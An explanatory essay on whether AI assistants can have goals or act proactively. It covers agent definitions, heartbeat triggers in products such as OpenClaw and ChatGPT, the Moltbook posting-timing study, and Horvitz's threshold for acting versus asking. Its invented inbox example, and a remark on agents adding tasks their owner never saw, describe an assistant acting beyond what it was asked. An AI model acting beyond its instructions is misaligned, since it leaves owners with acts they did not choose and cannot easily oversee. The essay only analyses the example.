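# Whether AI systems can be proactive or have goals, and what the words mean for software

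## The words agent, goal, proactive and intention

People first used the words agent, goal, proactive and intention to describe one another, and now also use them to describe computer programs. Researchers call certain AI programs agents and explain their behavior in terms of goals. Companies market assistants as "proactive" when they act without waiting for a question. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can have a goal or an intention at all, partly because they use the same word to mean different things.

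In an invented example, a woman runs an AI assistant that has access to her email. Her only instruction, given a week ago, was to check the inbox every half hour and tell her about anything urgent. While she is in a meeting, a timer starts the program. It reads the new mail, including a message from a colleague who would like to move Thursday's call to Friday. It writes a reply accepting Friday and saves it as a draft. Her instruction did not cover replies, and nobody else asked for one.

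This draft raises four questions: what started the assistant, whether there is a goal anywhere in the assistant, whether it intended the reply, and whose goal the reply served.

The timer was the trigger, meaning the event that makes a program run. The woman's week-old line is a standing instruction, which applies to later occasions without her repeating it. Reading the mail was unprompted, since no person's message set it off at the time, but she had asked for it in her standing instruction. The draft was both unprompted and unrequested, because she had not asked for a reply in any instruction, current or standing.

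Real products come close to this. OpenClaw is an assistant program that people reach through chat applications such as Telegram. By default, a timer starts its model every 30 minutes, according to its documentation page *Heartbeat*. An older copy of that page includes a sample task that checks for urgent unread email every half hour and flags anything time sensitive, but does not draft replies.

### How a language-model agent runs

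At the centre of such an assistant is a language model, a program that takes in a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Given "the cat sat on the", it will almost certainly suggest "mat", to take the example that the software developer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, uses. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the arithmetic. The probability of a whole sequence of words is a product, in which each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it:

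P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

To write a reply, the system picks a probable next piece of text, adds it to the existing text and repeats the process. The text that goes into the model is the prompt.

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that brought high rewards more likely. A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as π(s) → a, a function from a state s to an action a. A policy can be a few lines of handwritten code or billions of numbers produced by training. For the inbox assistant, the state is roughly the text in the prompt and the action is the model's next output.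 The reward normally belongs to training and has no role at 10:30 on Tuesday, so calling it the model's goal takes a side on a disputed question.

A model alone only produces text. What makes it a language-model agent is a second program, the harness, which calls the model repeatedly and gives it instructions, memory and tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Carried over to the inbox, the steps are these:

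1. The timer fires. The harness assembles a prompt out of the maker's general instructions, a list of the tools available, the woman's standing instruction and a short fixed text that stands where a user's message would go.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model's output is a request to call the mail tool.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, the text of the new mail, to the end of the prompt.
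4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model. This time the output is a request to save a draft, with the wording of the draft.
5. The harness saves the draft, adds a confirmation to the prompt and calls the model again.
6. The model's output contains no further tool request, only a closing message, and the loop stops.

Bolin notes that a single run of Codex can go round this loop hundreds of times. The harness sends the conversation so far with each new request, because the service that runs the model doesn't have to keep any of it. An assistant that works the same way has no model running between its half-hourly runs. Anything that connects Tuesday's draft with last week's instruction must be in stored text, the harness or the model's trained weights, so those are the places to look for a goal.

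The loop also shows that "without a prompt" is imprecise, because the model always receives a prompt, even when no person has just written one. OpenClaw's timer sends the model a fixed text as if it were a user's message. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar arrangement in another assistant, whose injected prompt includes an instruction to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed.

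### What makes a program an agent

At its barest, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Whether the word requires more than that has been in dispute for decades. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey that later writers still cite, report a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt: asking what an agent is embarrasses researchers on agents just as asking what intelligence is embarrasses researchers on AI. They then offer a "weak notion" of agency which they expect few to contest. An agent in this sense is a computer system with four properties:

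- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other agents, and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: besides responding to its environment, it shows goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative.

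The inbox assistant fits this list reasonably well. It runs while its owner is elsewhere, can exchange messages, and responds to new mail within half an hour. Whether it is pro-active is doubtful, because pro-activeness involves having a goal.

Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion of an agent, common among AI researchers. In this sense, an agent is a system that its makers think of or build using concepts more often applied to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some programmers have taken this idea literally and written programs with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions.

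Thirty years later, there were many more definitions. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls collecting 211 of them from Twitter users and having Google's Gemini model sort them into 13 groups. He settled on defining a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal in this definition is little more than a stopping condition. Willison explains that he included the phrase because the loop is not infinite. He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because in some systems one language model sets the goal for another.

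A stopping condition is very different from what most people mean by a goal. The inbox loop ends when the model outputs a message without a tool request, even if the draft is wrong or never reached the drafts folder. It is easy to introduce the word "goal" without noticing. Van Duijn and colleagues' introduction describes agents as things that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy, with no mention of goals, but a later chapter puts having goals first in its list of what agents do. Both passages also require learning, which would exclude an assistant whose model stays the same from week to week, unless changes in its stored text count as learning.

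### Two senses of "proactive"

For Wooldridge and Jennings, pro-activeness is initiative in pursuit of a goal, but product makers today mostly use the word to mean starting without a message from the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that let ChatGPT "start the conversation". Pulse did research overnight, drawing on the user's past chats and, if she allowed it, her email and calendar, and presented the results in the morning. A later help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, announces that the company is retiring the feature and moving "proactive work" into scheduled tasks. The user asks once for, say, a daily briefing, which then arrives every morning. Since she ordered the briefing herself, it is proactive only in that she doesn't have to type anything that day. Pulse went somewhat further because it chose topics by itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user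 who once asked about her urban garden later receives research on tomato varieties.

A program can be proactive in either sense without being proactive in the other. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (1998), Jennings, Wooldridge and Katia Sycara mention a program that displays an icon when new email arrives. A product maker could call it proactive because nobody prompts it. The three researchers accept that it is autonomous but decline to call it an agent, because it is not capable of flexible action to meet its design objectives, and their definition of flexible includes being pro-active. Now suppose that a person asks a coding agent to add a diagram to a document, and the agent, having read the code, also corrects an outdated paragraph. The correction looks like initiative even though the person prompted the agent. The product sense is closer to autonomy on the 1995 list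 than to pro-activeness.

One of the imaginary scenes that open Wooldridge and Jennings's survey satisfies both senses. An email arrives accepting a researcher's paper for a conference, and her digital assistant begins to look up travel options "without prompting". The inbox case closely resembles this one. The inbox assistant certainly started without a message from its owner, but it is harder to tell whether it took the initiative in pursuit of a goal. Something in the system may have been organised around getting the colleague an answer, or a message about moving a call may simply make a polite acceptance the most probable next text. Both accounts may be true, if the first describes at a higher level what the second describes in detail.

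### Stored goals, ascribed goals and intentions

The claim that the assistant has a goal may be about what is inside the program or about how best to describe it from outside. A stored goal is a state inside a system that specifies an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. The temperature set on a thermostat fits that definition. The inbox assistant's standing instruction is a fair candidate, because it specifies that the owner should hear about urgent mail, and the assistant would behave differently if she rewrote it. But the instruction does not specify that the colleague should get an answer. A stored goal behind the draft would have to be somewhere else, in the maker's general instructions, in text the model produced along the way, or in the model's trained numbers, which are much harder to read.

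An ascribed goal is one that an observer attributes to a system because it explains or predicts what the system does. The woman comes back from her meeting, finds the draft and thinks the system was trying to save her time. Her explanation may be useful even if nothing in the program corresponds to it. It may also be uninformative, since people can ascribe goals to nearly anything. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham on the light switch, which one could coherently describe as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits the facts but adds nothing to the simpler, mechanical one we already have. Wooldridge and Jennings think talk of beliefs and wants becomes worthwhile when a system is so complex that even a complete mechanical account is impractical to use. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting a system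 this way, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, the intentional stance.

Ascribed and stored goals need not match. One program might store a target temperature and compare the room's temperature with it, while another runs through a long list of fixed responses that happen to keep the room equally warm. An observer would ascribe the same goal to both, but only the first program stores it.

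An intention is a commitment to act for some end, which is more than having that end as a goal. A man may have had learning Italian as a goal for ten years without ever intending to do anything about it that week. To say that the assistant intended its reply is to claim that something in it settled on replying, not only that a reply came out. One influential test for acting intentionally comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. As Hong Yu Wong summarises it in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), a person acts intentionally exactly when she could explain, from her own point of view, why she did what she did. A language model will readily produce an answer when asked "why did you write this?", but that may not mean it can explain itself in this way.

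Philosophers also use the similar word "intentionality" to mean being about something. A belief, hope or fear that it will rain is about rain, though none of these is an intention. Wooldridge and Jennings use "intentional notions" in this broad sense, which covers both information attitudes, such as belief and knowledge, and pro-attitudes, which guide action. They list intention among the pro-attitudes, along with desire, obligation, commitment and choice. Dennett's "intentional stance" also takes its name from the broad sense. The sentence in the draft is about a call on Friday whether or not anything intended to write it. Wong mentions John Searle's view that AI systems have intentionality only derivatively. On such a view, the sentence is about Friday because people who read English understand it that way.

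The same suspicion applies to goals. Several definitions of an agent include somebody else's purpose. Jennings and Wooldridge, in a later chapter, define an agent as a system capable of autonomous action to meet its "design objectives", which are presumably the designer's. Willison (2025) copied another definition from OpenAI's press material, where an agent is a system that does work independently on behalf of the user. A derived goal is one that a system has only because its makers or users have it or read it into the system. If the inbox assistant had a derived goal, it isn't obvious whose it was. The owner wanted to hear about urgent mail, and the maker wanted a helpful product. The colleague wanted Friday, which was the day given in the draft, although the owner may have preferred Thursday.

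### The range of answers

Views range from denying that programs can have goals and intentions to taking it for granted. Wong describes sceptics who think that saying AI systems do things is a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains. Willison uses the word "goal" in his definition of an agent, but holds that people can form their own goals and intentions and that AI agents cannot. Others would grant programs only derived goals. Among those who think the question open, Wong distinguishes a behavioural approach, which looks for agency in what a system does, from an architectural one, which requires a certain kind of mechanism or organisation inside it. Two programs that behave alike would get the same answer under the behavioural approach, but might get different answers under the architectural one. One could also accept that programs have goals but deny that they have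 intentions, or give different answers for a thermostat, a chess program and the inbox assistant. Many AI researchers start by assuming that their systems are agents. Wong complains that Russell and Norvig's standard textbook does this, and van Duijn and colleagues do it when they write that agents have goals.

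## What sets off a program that nobody has just prompted

When an assistant acts when nobody has written to it, some other event has made its harness call the model. That event may be a timer going off, a change in data the program monitors, a message from another program, or a follow-up the assistant scheduled itself.

A timer fires whether or not anything has happened, so many of the runs it starts have nothing to do. Starting a run only when data changes avoids this. Since 29 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a change in a connected app can start an automation in ChatGPT. The user describes what ChatGPT should follow and what it should do with a match, such as prepare a summary when new information arrives in a certain channel. The inbox assistant looks similar from outside, but it checks for new mail only when a timer starts it.

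Other programs can also trigger an agent. OpenClaw has a command that places a line of text in the agent's queue and either starts a run at once or leaves the text for the next scheduled run. A long background job can use this command to signal that it has finished. The sender may itself be an agent acting on a message from a third program, in which case the last human message came several steps earlier.

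Some agents also schedule their own later runs. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for long projects, "schedules its own tasks", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. In OpenClaw, the list of things to check is an ordinary text file that the agent can edit if its owner asks. Each task on the list can have its own interval, and the program skips a run when no task is due. A task the agent added on Tuesday can therefore be the only reason the model runs on Wednesday. The agent still acts with the owner's permission, but she may never have seen the task.

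### One heartbeat, from the timer to the reply

OpenClaw calls its periodic run a heartbeat. Its timer usually ticks every half hour, or every hour with some kinds of login to Anthropic's models. At each tick, ordinary code first checks whether to call the language model, and many ticks end without a call. The code skips the run outside the hours the owner has set, and postpones it if the agent is busy or another scheduled job is in progress. It also skips the run if the checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, exists but is empty.

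If the run goes ahead, the model receives a fixed message in place of a user's, with instructions to read the checklist if there is one, follow it strictly, leave alone old tasks from earlier chats, and reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. By default the run happens in the owner's main conversation, so the model also receives that conversation's history. According to OpenClaw, the model then processes about 100,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, per run, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session.

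The model can use its tools as in any other run, for example to read mail, look at a calendar or write a file. By default, it has ten minutes. If its final output is the agreed code with no more than 300 characters of other text, the harness discards the reply without notifying the owner. Any other output counts as an alert, but the owner receives alerts only after choosing a destination, because the default is "none". The chat history the owner sees omits the timer's prompts and the empty acknowledgements, though the stored transcript can still contain them.

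The fixed text was looser in January 2026, when, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), it included instructions to "consider outstanding tasks" and to check up sometimes on "your human" during the day. The newer page still describes the default prompt as "intentionally broad" and explains those two phrases, although the prompt no longer contains them. The timer stayed at 30 minutes. Under the January text, a model could reasonably have searched last week's chats for unfinished tasks, which the later text forbids.

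An empty checklist file stops the run, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and, in OpenClaw's words, "the model decides what to do".

### What starts the assistants that companies sell

OpenAI and Meta offer similar arrangements that don't require users to edit a configuration file. ChatGPT Pulse ran on a nightly timer. Users had to leave ChatGPT's memory on, including its access to their past chats. OpenAI kept Gmail and Google Calendar off until users allowed "proactive activity" for each. Users could also request topics, and OpenAI aimed to include any requested before 10 p.m. in the next morning's update.

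OpenAI supplies wording for setting up the scheduled tasks that replace Pulse. The user asks for daily suggestions, based on her past chats and emails, that she "might find useful or interesting". She sets the schedule, but ChatGPT still chooses the subjects.

Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026, require more setting up. The user gives her dot a goal and connects the apps it needs. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that she also sets rules for which actions the dot may take freely, which need her approval and which it may not take. In one advertised use, a dot investigates a software bug as soon as somebody mentions it in Slack, a workplace chat application, so the trigger is a change in data the dot watches. A dot with no task does "proactive research" through connections that let it read but not send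 or change anything. In late October OpenAI began letting dots text some American users with updates that may be relevant to them.

Something also has to start the model behind a dot, although OpenAI calls dots "always-on". The release notes do not specify what triggers research that no user assigned.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant that also starts with a goal from the user, who chooses which apps it can use and how much access it has to them. Muse keeps working after she closes the app, and contacts her when something changes or it needs her approval. It also stores details she has mentioned, even once, and uses them to make suggestions "unprompted". In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video she saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta promises that Muse will check with her before it sends an email or buys anything. It can complete other tasks that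 Meta considers "low-risk" without her approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*.

Most of these accounts are the companies' own product announcements. They are better evidence of what a user must switch on than of how well the software works unprompted. In each case, the user gives the software access to her data beforehand, and she usually supplies a goal or a schedule too.

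### Unprompted acts and unrequested acts

Most of what these assistants do is unprompted, but it may still count as requested because users set up so much beforehand. This is hard to judge when an instruction names an outcome and leaves the means open. Suppose a woman tells Muse to get a better price for her car, and overnight it drafts messages to three dealers. Nobody prompted those drafts, and she didn't ask for drafts or dealers, but they serve the goal she gave it. An instruction to send whatever she might find useful is even vaguer and could cover almost anything.

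Permission is different from a prompt or a request. If a woman's rules let her dot change her calendar freely, she has allowed it to move her Thursday meeting, but she has not asked it to. An act can therefore be permitted without being prompted or requested. This is closest to what people mean when they praise an employee for taking the initiative. Some of the incidents that alarm people differ only in that nobody had permitted the act.

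A person may also prompt a program with a request that the program itself suggested. In October 2026 OpenAI began testing a Codex feature that suggests the user's next message. The user presses Tab to accept the suggestion and must still send it herself. Whatever Codex does next is a prompted act under the definition used here, because her message set it off, even if she would never have thought of the request.

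### The objection that it is only a scheduled job

A sceptic can accept all of this and deny that any of it is new. Computers have run jobs at fixed times for decades. OpenClaw itself describes the heartbeat as a "scheduled" turn, and VentureBeat's *ChatGPT Pulse delivers daily personalized research* says that AI agents typically need some sort of trigger from the workflow. Every call to a language model has an input. On this view, the inbox assistant is a scheduled job that runs an unusually elaborate program, and "proactive" is a marketing term.

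Something still sets off a program that nobody has just prompted, but human acts have causes too. A nurse on the night shift begins her round because the clock has reached two, and a man rings his sister because a letter came from the bank. If an outside cause were enough to rule out initiative, people would hardly ever show any. It seems more useful to ask how much of what is done the trigger determines. The clock determines when the nurse sets out, but not that she will stop at the fourth bed, notice the patient's breathing and call a doctor.

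Programs differ a great deal in how much is fixed before they start. A nightly backup copies a certain folder to a second disk at two o'clock. The files change, but anyone who has read the script knows what the program will do with them. When a timer starts a check for urgent mail, the instruction requires the assistant to read the inbox but leaves open which messages it will flag and how it will describe them. When OpenClaw runs with no checklist, or a dot has no task, the trigger fixes very little beyond the starting time. Unlike the backup, an agent that picks its own task resembles the nurse in this respect.

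The sceptic may correctly reply that the trigger is only part of the input, and that the draft follows completely once you add the new mail, the chat history, the model's trained numbers and the random draws the system uses to pick each piece of text. But the whole state of the nurse's brain and the ward may determine what she does in the same way, so this argument is about determinism in general rather than schedules.

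Initiative requires more than an open choice. What a program does must also vary with the circumstances in a way that serves some end, as when a program finds the one invoice that has not gone out. A program that deleted one file at random every night would be hard to predict from its trigger, but nobody would credit it with initiative. So the reply to the sceptic shows that these systems are more than timers, but leaves undecided whether they have goals.

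Unlike the model, which is idle between heartbeats, the nurse goes on listening and thinking between rounds, and any noise may start her early. The model never starts itself, because the timer belongs to the harness. The assistant as a whole, including the harness, does start itself, somewhat as a sleeper wakes by her own body clock. But the owner chose the interval between heartbeats and can set it to zero to switch them off.

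### Telling the trigger from posting times

The question of what had set off an agent's acts became public in early 2026. Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January. Within days its agents appeared to be debating their consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. But owners could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let people post directly under any agent's name.

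Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate scheduled posts from human-prompted ones by their timing. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, whose heartbeat woke them to look at the forum every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to its timer would post at fairly even intervals, and that an owner's instructions, which might come at any moment, would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean:

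CoV = σ / μ

An invented account that posts at intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has a mean interval of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Another, with intervals of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 12 minutes and 15 hours 36 minutes, has the same mean but a CoV of about 1.67.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments over fourteen days and classified the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times. Li based the measure only on posts, because agents often comment in reaction to something.

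| CoV of intervals between posts | Li's reading | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | ambiguous | 29.9% |
| above 1.0 | human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li then traced six of the viral themes to the accounts where they began. None started with a clearly autonomous account. Four either declined sharply after the forum shut down and restarted or came from accounts with irregular timing, one came from the forum's design, and one was mixed.

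The shutdown also provided the main test of the method. The security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. If irregular accounts have people closely involved, they should come back first. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. The 36.9% differs from the 54.8% in the main classification, perhaps because it covers a different set of accounts, but 87.7% is well above both. The test suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show that those owners prompted any particular post.

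Li also expected promotional language and certain features of the owners' Twitter accounts to go together with irregular timing, but neither did (P = 0.20 and P = 0.42). Li takes this to mean that the signals capture separate kinds of human influence. It could equally mean that the timing measure is a poor guide to human influence.

There is also a simple way for an agent with a perfect timer to look irregular, which is to wake and post nothing. Suppose it posts on a fraction p of its wakings, independently each time. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p, and dividing the second by the first gives

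CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half its wakings has a CoV of about 0.71, which puts it in the ambiguous class even though no person has intervened. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its wakings to count as autonomous. The CoV never goes above 1 in this model, so skipped wakings alone would not explain Li's largest class, where the CoV is above 1. Bursts of posts would explain it, and a program can produce bursts without human help.

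*Form Without Function* (2026), another analysis of Moltbook, found such bursts when it examined posts and comments by the 100 most active agents. Ninety-nine of the agents had irregular intervals, with a CoV of 0.7 or more, but the median gap between actions was under four minutes, and for many agents under one minute. The paper treats this pace as a strong sign of automation, since people do not keep it up. Irregular timing therefore accompanies automation here, although it suggests human involvement in the other study. The samples and counts differ, and both readings may be right about their own accounts, but irregular timing alone cannot identify the trigger.

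Regular timing is better evidence that a timer started the run, but it does not show who chose the content. Li acknowledges that an owner can have an agent post advertisements at every heartbeat, and the agent's timing will then look autonomous.

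## How a proactive assistant decides whether to act, ask or stay silent

When a timer or a new email starts an assistant, the best thing for it to do is often nothing. If it offers help too readily, its owner will switch it off, and if it hardly ever offers help, it is of little use. Its makers need a rule for when an unrequested act is worth the interruption.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule that researchers on proactive assistants still cite. Horvitz was working at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that helped people use Outlook's email and calendar. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment because of it. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

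### The threshold for acting

Write p for the probability that the user has a certain goal G, given evidence such as the words of the email. The system can act (A) or not (¬A), and she either has the goal or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each has a utility u, a number for how good that outcome is for her. The expected utility of a choice is the average over its two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

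EU(A) = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

EU(¬A) = p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

Let b be what acting gains when she has the goal, u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), and let c be what it costs when she does not, u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pb − (1 − p)c. If b and c are both positive, this is above zero exactly when

p > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which Horvitz writes as p*.

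Suppose a right guess scores 1 (b = 1), a wrong interruption loses 3 (c = 3) and doing nothing scores 0. The system should then act only if its guess has a probability above 0.75 of being right. At a probability of 0.8, acting scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, which is better than the 0 for doing nothing. At 0.7, acting scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the system should stay silent even though its guess is probably right.

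The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the user is deep in other work and an interruption would do 9 units of harm, the threshold rises to 0.9. If she is in a hurry and going without needed help would do her 2 units of harm, b becomes 3 and the threshold falls to 0.5. Horvitz describes both shifts, but without these numbers.

The decision also depends on how much the system proposes to do. Suppose the inbox assistant estimates a 60% chance that its owner would accept the move to Friday, and that either drafting or sending a wanted acceptance gains 1. She can delete an unwanted draft in a few seconds, a loss of perhaps 0.25, so the threshold for drafting is 20%. An unwanted acceptance that has already reached her colleague might mean a loss of 9, which puts the threshold for sending at 90%. The assistant should therefore save the draft and not send it. LookOut followed a similar principle.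 When it couldn't find a definite time in a message, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user.

LookOut took its probability from a text classifier, which Horvitz first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. The classifier kept learning from whether the user opened her calendar after reading a message. She could change the default utilities, or skip them and set the thresholds herself. A user who sets the threshold at 0.75 is in effect treating a wrong interruption as three times as bad as a right guess is good.

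### Asking first

An unwanted question usually does less harm than a mistaken act, but a welcome one is worth less than doing what the user wanted. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user has the goal and −3 if she does not, that asking is worth 0.8 or −0.2 in the same two cases, and that silence is worth 0. If p is the probability that she has the goal, the expected utility of acting is 4p − 3, and that of asking is 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p), or p − 0.2. The system should then stay silent when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and act when it is higher. The option of asking raises the threshold for acting from 0.75 to about 0.93, because acting now has to be better than asking as well as better than silence. If an unwanted question were worth −2.5 instead of −0.2, asking would not be the best choice at any probability.

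Horvitz also considered when LookOut should ask. He measured how long people read a message before turning to their calendars and found that longer messages took longer, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer on those messages. If the user did not answer, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

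An experiment gives some support to asking first. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent for group conversations that can either speak up or raise a hand and wait for permission. Participants rated it less intrusive when it raised a hand (4.70) than when it spoke up (3.57), with higher scores meaning less intrusive. They always used the hand-raising version second, so getting used to the agent may explain part of the difference. They rated its timing about the same in both versions.

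### How current systems choose

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of research on always-on assistants, also weighs the benefit of acting against the burden of interrupting the user. According to An, two groups of researchers have studied this trade-off while rarely citing each other. The first, working from 1999 to 2017, modelled the burden rigorously but had no software that could do much after interrupting. Researchers in the second group, which began in 2024, have capable software but account for the burden only piecemeal, for example with a penalty for false alarms.

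In the simplest current design, a language model receives a record of what the user has been doing and is told to output either a suggestion or nothing. Nobody specifies a probability or how bad a mistake would be. Any threshold for making a suggestion is implicit in the prompt and the model's weights, and the user can't adjust it as she could in LookOut.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Agent*, built an assistant of this kind for desktop computers. Its record includes keystrokes, web pages and clipboard contents, turned into sentences such as "The user opens a new browser tab". They also trained a second language model, called a reward model, to judge each suggestion in place of a person. Three annotators judged every suggestion in the training material, and could reject all the suggestions for an event if they saw no sign that the user needed anything. On 120 test cases, the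 reward model's verdicts closely matched the annotators'. GPT-4o, without this training, accepted nearly everything, including every suggestion in the cases where annotators thought the user needed no help.

The reward model can also check a suggestion before the assistant makes it. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o draft a suggestion, receive the reward model's feedback and revise. False alarms fell from 52% to 45% of its suggestions, but the share of needs it met fell from 98% to 57%, because it tended to go silent after feedback.

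Both methods run a language model even when the assistant stays silent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, note that the demonstration version of Lu's assistant checks every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. They replaced these checks with a much smaller predictor. It represents the user's session as a graph that links each event to the files, applications and web pages involved, so two edits to the same script both link to that script. From this graph, it computes one score for whether to offer help and others for which files and pages matter. The language model runs only when the score for offering help reaches 0.5, and it receives the list of relevant items along with the history.

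The predictor took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while the language models that Liu and colleagues tried took from 40 milliseconds to almost 4 seconds. It was also better at picking out the events that called for help. Given a random event that called for help and a random one that didn't, it would score the first higher about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model and 50% by chance. That is still far from reliable, and the language models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

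Liu and colleagues also tested the complete arrangement with 14 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, against the same models deciding for themselves under similar instructions. They scored the suggestions by F1, which combines precision, the share of suggestions that the user accepts, with recall, the share of needs that the assistant meets:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

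F1 was higher with the predictor for all 14 models, by 12.7 points on average. Most of this gain seems to come from better suggestions rather than better timing. Replacing the list of relevant items with random ones lowered average F1 by 8.6 points, while removing the trigger and running the language model at every event lowered it by only 3.2. At least in this setting, a language model is apparently not needed to decide when to speak.

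In Horvitz's formula, a threshold of 0.5 would mean that a wrong interruption does as much harm as a right guess does good. The formula applies only loosely here because the predictor's score is not an accurate probability, and Liu and colleagues did not base their threshold on the harm of interrupting someone. They used 0.5 for every language model and found that F1 changed little for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

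### Suggestions that users accept

The F1 scores come from ProactiveBench, a test by Lu and colleagues that uses 233 events recorded from real computer use. An assistant is right if it makes a suggestion the user would accept, or makes none when the user needs no help. The user's verdict comes from the reward model. The "trained" version of Qwen2-7B in the table was trained on 6,790 events, most of them generated by a language model.

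| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.5% | 37.3% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 45.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 48.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 44.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained | 100.0% | 49.8% | 66.5% |

Most of the models met nearly every need, but more than half of their suggestions were unwanted. For instance, GPT-4o mini offered a quick-start guide when the user had only opened a code editor.

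Whether such an assistant is worth having depends on how much a bad suggestion harms the user, which F1 does not measure. If a good suggestion gains the user 1 and a bad one loses 3, the best precision in the table gives an average of 0.498 − 3 × 0.502, or about −1 per suggestion, so the user would be better off with no suggestions. If a bad suggestion loses only 0.2, the average is about 0.4. The smaller loss may be more realistic here, because the assistant waits for the user to agree before it does anything, which makes its suggestions closer to asking than to acting in Horvitz's terms.

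These models date from 2024. When Liu and colleagues ran newer ones on the same test without the predictor, some stayed silent too often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 71%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 52%.

An unrelated test, also called *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026), asked 22 models that accept images questions they could not answer from the picture, such as what is behind some blocks. In this test, a proactive model asks the user to move the blocks. Most models either guessed or declined to answer, and larger models were not consistently better. A model that asks for help here is still responding to a user's question, so this ability has little to do with acting unprompted.

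*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates deciding when to help from deciding how. It uses over 500 hours of recorded computer use, mainly by students, divided into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved a language model. The assistant should predict from earlier activity when the user will turn to a language model and what she will want from it. People turned to language models in bursts, scoring 0.787 on a burstiness scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.166 when a language model chose from the same possible moments. However, the recordings show when people sought help, which may differ from when they would have welcomed an offer. They don't identify times when someone would have been glad of help but didn't think to ask.

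Other researchers object to how such tests score timing. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) criticises the usual practice of designating a single correct moment, and instead compares the timing of a fixed contribution to a group chat with the participants' judgements. *FLUID* (2026) uses a window that opens when the need appears and closes when help is no longer useful, and the score varies within that window. A yes-or-no score would not show whether a reminder to turn off the oven was early, late or useless.

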